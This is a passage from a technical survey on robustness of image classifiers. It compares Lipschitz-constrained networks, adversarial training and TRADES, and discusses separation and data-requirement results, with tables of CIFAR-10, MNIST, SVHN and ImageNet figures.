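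At the other extreme, as τ approaches zero, training maximises the average certified margin, counting wrong predictions as negative, which can make a classifier much less accurate. For example, class A has 20 points on a line at 0, 4, 8, …, 76, and class B has 20 at 3, 7, 11, …, 79. The 1-Lipschitz function with the largest average margin rises by 3 from each A to the B on its right, then falls by at most 1 before the next A. It therefore climbs overall from left to right, and no threshold classifies more than 21 of the 40 points correctly. The signed distance function has a smaller average margin but classifies all 40 correctly, each with a certified radius of at least 0.5.

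### Accurate and smooth classifiers exist

One can measure whether the data force a network to be steep. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, searched four image datasets for the closest pairs of images with different labels. The table gives the smallest ℓ∞ distances. Restricted ImageNet uses a subset of ImageNet's classes.

| Dataset | Between training images | Between test and training images | Usual attack budget |
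|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |

The figures leave out a few very noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels, such as three of the 73,257 images in SVHN. A classifier can be robust at two images of different classes only if the distance between them is at least twice the perturbation budget, and every distance in the table meets this condition.

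Yang and colleagues then prove that such separation is enough for a classifier to be both accurate and robust. Suppose any two images of different classes are at least 2r apart. Let f_i(x) be the distance from x to the nearest possible image of class i, divided by r, and predict the class with the smallest f_i. At an image of class y, f_y is 0 and every other f_i is at least 2. A perturbation smaller than r changes each of these values by less than 1, so f_y stays below 1 and the others stay above 1. The classifier therefore labels every possible image correctly, even after such a perturbation, and no f_i has a slope above 1/r. For CIFAR-10, a minimum distance of 0.212 would allow r = 0.106, or about 27/255, more than three times the usual perturbation budget.

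This result weakens the claim that robustness and accuracy must conflict. Tsipras and colleagues constructed a distribution for which the two do conflict, but its classes overlap, and Yang and colleagues argue that real image classes don't. However, Yang and colleagues measured only finite datasets, and images outside them could lie closer to images of another class. Their construction also uses the distance to every possible image of a class, and no training set contains all of those images.

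### Similar slopes, different robustness

If smoother classifiers exist, the training methods that produce them should also produce the most robust classifiers. Yang and colleagues tested this by searching around each test image, within the attack budget, for the largest ratio of output change (in ℓ1) to input change (in ℓ∞). In the table, slope is the average of these ratios, and accuracy is the percentage of test images classified correctly under ten steps of PGD. Robust self-training combines the losses on clean and perturbed images, and β is the weight that TRADES gives to keeping predictions stable.

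| Training method | CIFAR-10 slope | CIFAR-10 attacked accuracy | Restricted ImageNet slope | Restricted ImageNet attacked accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 425.7 | 0.0 | 32,229 | 7.9 |
| Gradient penalty | 28.5 | 21.3 | 887 | 62.1 |
| Local linearity penalty | 94.7 | 22.1 | 4,796 | 52.6 |
| Robust self-training | 23.8 | 41.8 | 394 | 81.4 |
| Adversarial training | 26.2 | 43.5 | 288 | 82.3 |
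| TRADES, β = 1 | 28.0 | 43.7 | 2,145 | 79.9 |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 13.1 | 48.6 | 201 | 82.1 |

Ordinary networks are by far the steepest and least robust, and the methods with the highest accuracy under attack mostly have small slopes. Among the other methods, though, a smaller slope does not reliably mean higher accuracy under attack. On CIFAR-10, the gradient penalty and TRADES with β = 1 gave almost the same slope, but TRADES had twice the accuracy under attack. On Restricted ImageNet, TRADES with β = 1 was more than twice as steep as the gradient penalty, yet its accuracy under attack was 18 points higher. In the smaller of two MNIST networks, TRADES with β = 6 had a slope of 2.9 and 93.7% accuracy under attack, while adversarial training had a slope of 8.8 and 97.2% accuracy.

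Part of the explanation may be that the slopes are not divided by the margins, so the comparison mixes differences in output scale with differences in robustness. Some of the methods also performed below their best. Yang and colleagues say they did not tune any method for top performance, and Qin and colleagues reported 52.8% on CIFAR-10 for their own version of the local linearity penalty.

The robust methods did much worse on new images than on training images. For example, with adversarial training on CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack was about 93% on training images and 43.5% on test images. The trained network was therefore robust around nearly all the training images but fewer than half of the new ones.

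Yang and colleagues tried to close this gap with dropout, which does not directly limit slopes. On SVHN with β = 3, dropout raised TRADES's accuracy under attack from 54.4% to 62.4%, cut the gap between training and test images from 33 points to 8, and halved the slope on test images. So a method for improving generalisation also made the network smoother. On CIFAR-10, dropout helped TRADES too, but it made the adversarially trained network slightly steeper, with a slope of 31.6, and hardly changed that network's accuracy under attack.

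### How much data robust classification needs

Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, offer an explanation for this gap. They construct problems where a perfectly robust classifier exists and an accurate one is easy to learn, but no algorithm can learn a robust one from the available data.

Suppose each of 50,000 training inputs has 23 coordinates. The first 22 are each 1 or −1 at random. An arbitrary rule assigns a label, 1 or −1, to each of their roughly 4.2 million combinations, and the last coordinate is the label times a tiny number δ. A classifier that uses the sign of the last coordinate is always right, but a perturbation of length δ can set that coordinate to zero. A classifier that applies the rule to the signs of the first 22 coordinates is also always right, and it withstands any perturbation shorter than 1.

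Learning the second classifier requires knowing the rule. Once the attacker has erased the last coordinate, the training set gives the labels of at most 50,000 combinations, or 1.2% of the total. If the rule is random, any algorithm can only guess the other labels, so its average robust accuracy cannot exceed about 50.6%. Each additional coordinate doubles the number of combinations, so the data needed for robustness grows exponentially with the dimension.

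The vulnerable classifier in this example is already smooth. Its score is the last coordinate, which has a Lipschitz constant of 1, and its certified radius of δ equals the true distance to the boundary. It is vulnerable because the feature it uses is small. Requiring a margin much larger than δ would rule out this feature, but the training data don't contain enough information to replace it.

CIFAR-10 has some of the same structure. Prach and Lampert split the images into principal components, which are directions ordered by how much the images vary along them. They trained networks on selected directions. The table gives percentages of test images, with a certified radius of 36/255.

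| Principal components kept | Share of variance | Accuracy, ordinary network | Certified accuracy, 1-Lipschitz network |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 3,072 | 100 | 94 | 62 |
| 1 to 512 | 98 | 91 | 61 |
| 1 to 16 | 72 | 43 | 31 |
| 1 to 16 and 513 to 3,072 | 74 | 86 | 35 |

Components 513 to 3,072 contain only 2% of the variance, but an ordinary network trained on them alone reached 85% accuracy. The 1-Lipschitz network could not use them, and removing them lowered its accuracy by only one point. Removing components 17 to 512 lowered the ordinary network's accuracy by 8 points and the 1-Lipschitz network's by 27.

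The difficulty also lies in the directions with large variance. Without the faint directions, the ordinary network still had 91% accuracy and the 1-Lipschitz network still certified only 61% of the images.

When Prach and Lampert trained 1-Lipschitz networks on subsets of CIFAR-10, each doubling of the training set raised certified accuracy by about 5 points. They trained for more epochs on the smaller sets to keep total computation the same. More computation without more data helped much less. Capacity was not the obstacle at this scale, since a fully connected 1-Lipschitz network fitted nearly all the training images with a certified radius of 1, about seven times the usual test radius. Its certified accuracy on new images was far lower.

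They also estimated how much data the simplest robust method, a nearest-neighbour classifier, would need. It copies the label of the closest training image, so it becomes robust once every new image has a training image of its own class close enough. Based on how quickly the distance to the nearest image shrinks as the CIFAR-10 training set grows, they estimated that reducing it to about 1 would take at least 10^31 images. A neural network may need far fewer, but the estimate shows how a robust classifier can exist for separated classes, as Yang and colleagues proved, and still not be learnable from CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images.

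### Attacked accuracy at the same budget

Certified accuracy puts adversarially trained networks at a disadvantage, because they come with no proof of robustness. It is fairer to attack them and the Lipschitz-bounded networks using the same norm and budget. The most accurate 1-Lipschitz networks bound the effect of Euclidean perturbations, so their certificates guarantee little at the usual ℓ∞ budget. SortNet bounds the effect of ℓ∞ perturbations directly. The table compares the published CIFAR-10 results from earlier sections, in percent, at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

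| Network | Accuracy | Attacked accuracy | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm-constrained layers, tested by Liang and Huang (2021) | 72.2 | 8.4 | not stated here |
| SortNet (2022) | 54.8 | 41.5 | PGD |
| Adversarial training, fixed budget (2023) | 85.7 | 53.2 | AutoAttack |
| DyART (2023) | 85.6 | 54.7 | AutoAttack |

SortNet is about 12 points behind standard adversarial training under attack. The different attacks do not explain this gap, because SortNet was tested with PGD, which is weaker than AutoAttack. A stronger attack could lower SortNet's result only slightly, since its certified accuracy is 40.4%. Extra data widens the gap, since DyART reached 63.9% with generated images.

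The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the constraint, because SortNet is fully connected and the adversarially trained networks are convolutional. But architecture may matter less than expected. In Prach and Lampert's Euclidean experiments, convolutional and fully connected 1-Lipschitz networks had very similar certified accuracy after long training.

### What each intervention changed

The experiments differ in whether they changed the scale of the outputs, the slope near images, the margins or the data.

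| Intervention | Changed | Left unchanged or unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing the logits by the Lipschitz constant | constant becomes 1 | boundary, accuracy and robustness |
| Penalising layer norms | layer norms fall | no reliable gain in robust accuracy |
| Penalising the loss gradient | slope near images falls, robustness rises | half the attacked accuracy of TRADES at a similar slope on CIFAR-10 |
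| Adversarial training | slope and curvature near images fall, robustness rises | global constant has no limit, large gap between training and test images |
| 1-Lipschitz layers with a loss that ignores output scale | constant at most 1 | certified accuracy of 0% |
| The same layers with a loss that rewards output scale | certified accuracy rises to 61.7% | constant still at most 1, accuracy falls from 93.2% to 76.8% |
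| More training data for 1-Lipschitz networks | certified accuracy rises | limit on the constant |

The two rows about the loss come from one architecture that Prach and Lampert designed for the purpose. Their loss divides the logits by their standard deviation plus a number t. With t = 0, shrinking all the logits has no effect on the loss, so a low loss does not require large certified margins. With t = 0.1, small logits raise the loss. The layers, data and limit on the Lipschitz constant were the same in both cases, so the constraint by itself evidently accounts for none of the certified accuracy. The network trained with t = 0 may still have had some robustness that its certificates missed, since its certified accuracy of 0% is reported without attack results.

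### Smoothness as the target or the by-product

The best argument for bounding the Lipschitz constant is that it works regardless of what made the network vulnerable. If the slope is small enough relative to the margin throughout a ball around an input, no attack within that ball can succeed, including attacks that nobody has invented. Adversarial training lacks this guarantee because, as Brau and colleagues explain, it can only approximate the worst perturbation of each image and so minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss. Bounding the constant also gives cross-entropy a minimum, which it otherwise lacks. Béthune and colleagues prove that some 1-Lipschitz function attains this minimum and that the temperature controls its trade-off between accuracy and robustness radius.

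On the opposing view, a network is steep because of the features it uses. Ilyas and colleagues proposed that adversarial examples arise from patterns that predict the class of new images but are small enough for an attacker to reverse. A network that relies on such patterns has to respond decisively to small differences in its input. Requiring a margin stops the network from using these patterns, which would explain the drop in accuracy from 93.2% to 76.8%, but it does not make the network learn the larger patterns that people presumably use. The "law of robustness" is a complementary explanation, under which fitting noisy data smoothly takes many more parameters than merely fitting it.

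The two views are compatible, since a feature can cause a steep slope and the slope can let a perturbation change the answer. But they suggest different ways to improve robustness next. In the earlier comparison at 36/255, replacing Cayley layers with BRONet's raised certified accuracy by only 0.6 points, while adding generated images raised BRONet's result by 7.7 points with the same number of parameters and the same limit on the constant. If the form of the constraint were the main obstacle, better 1-Lipschitz layers should bring large gains.
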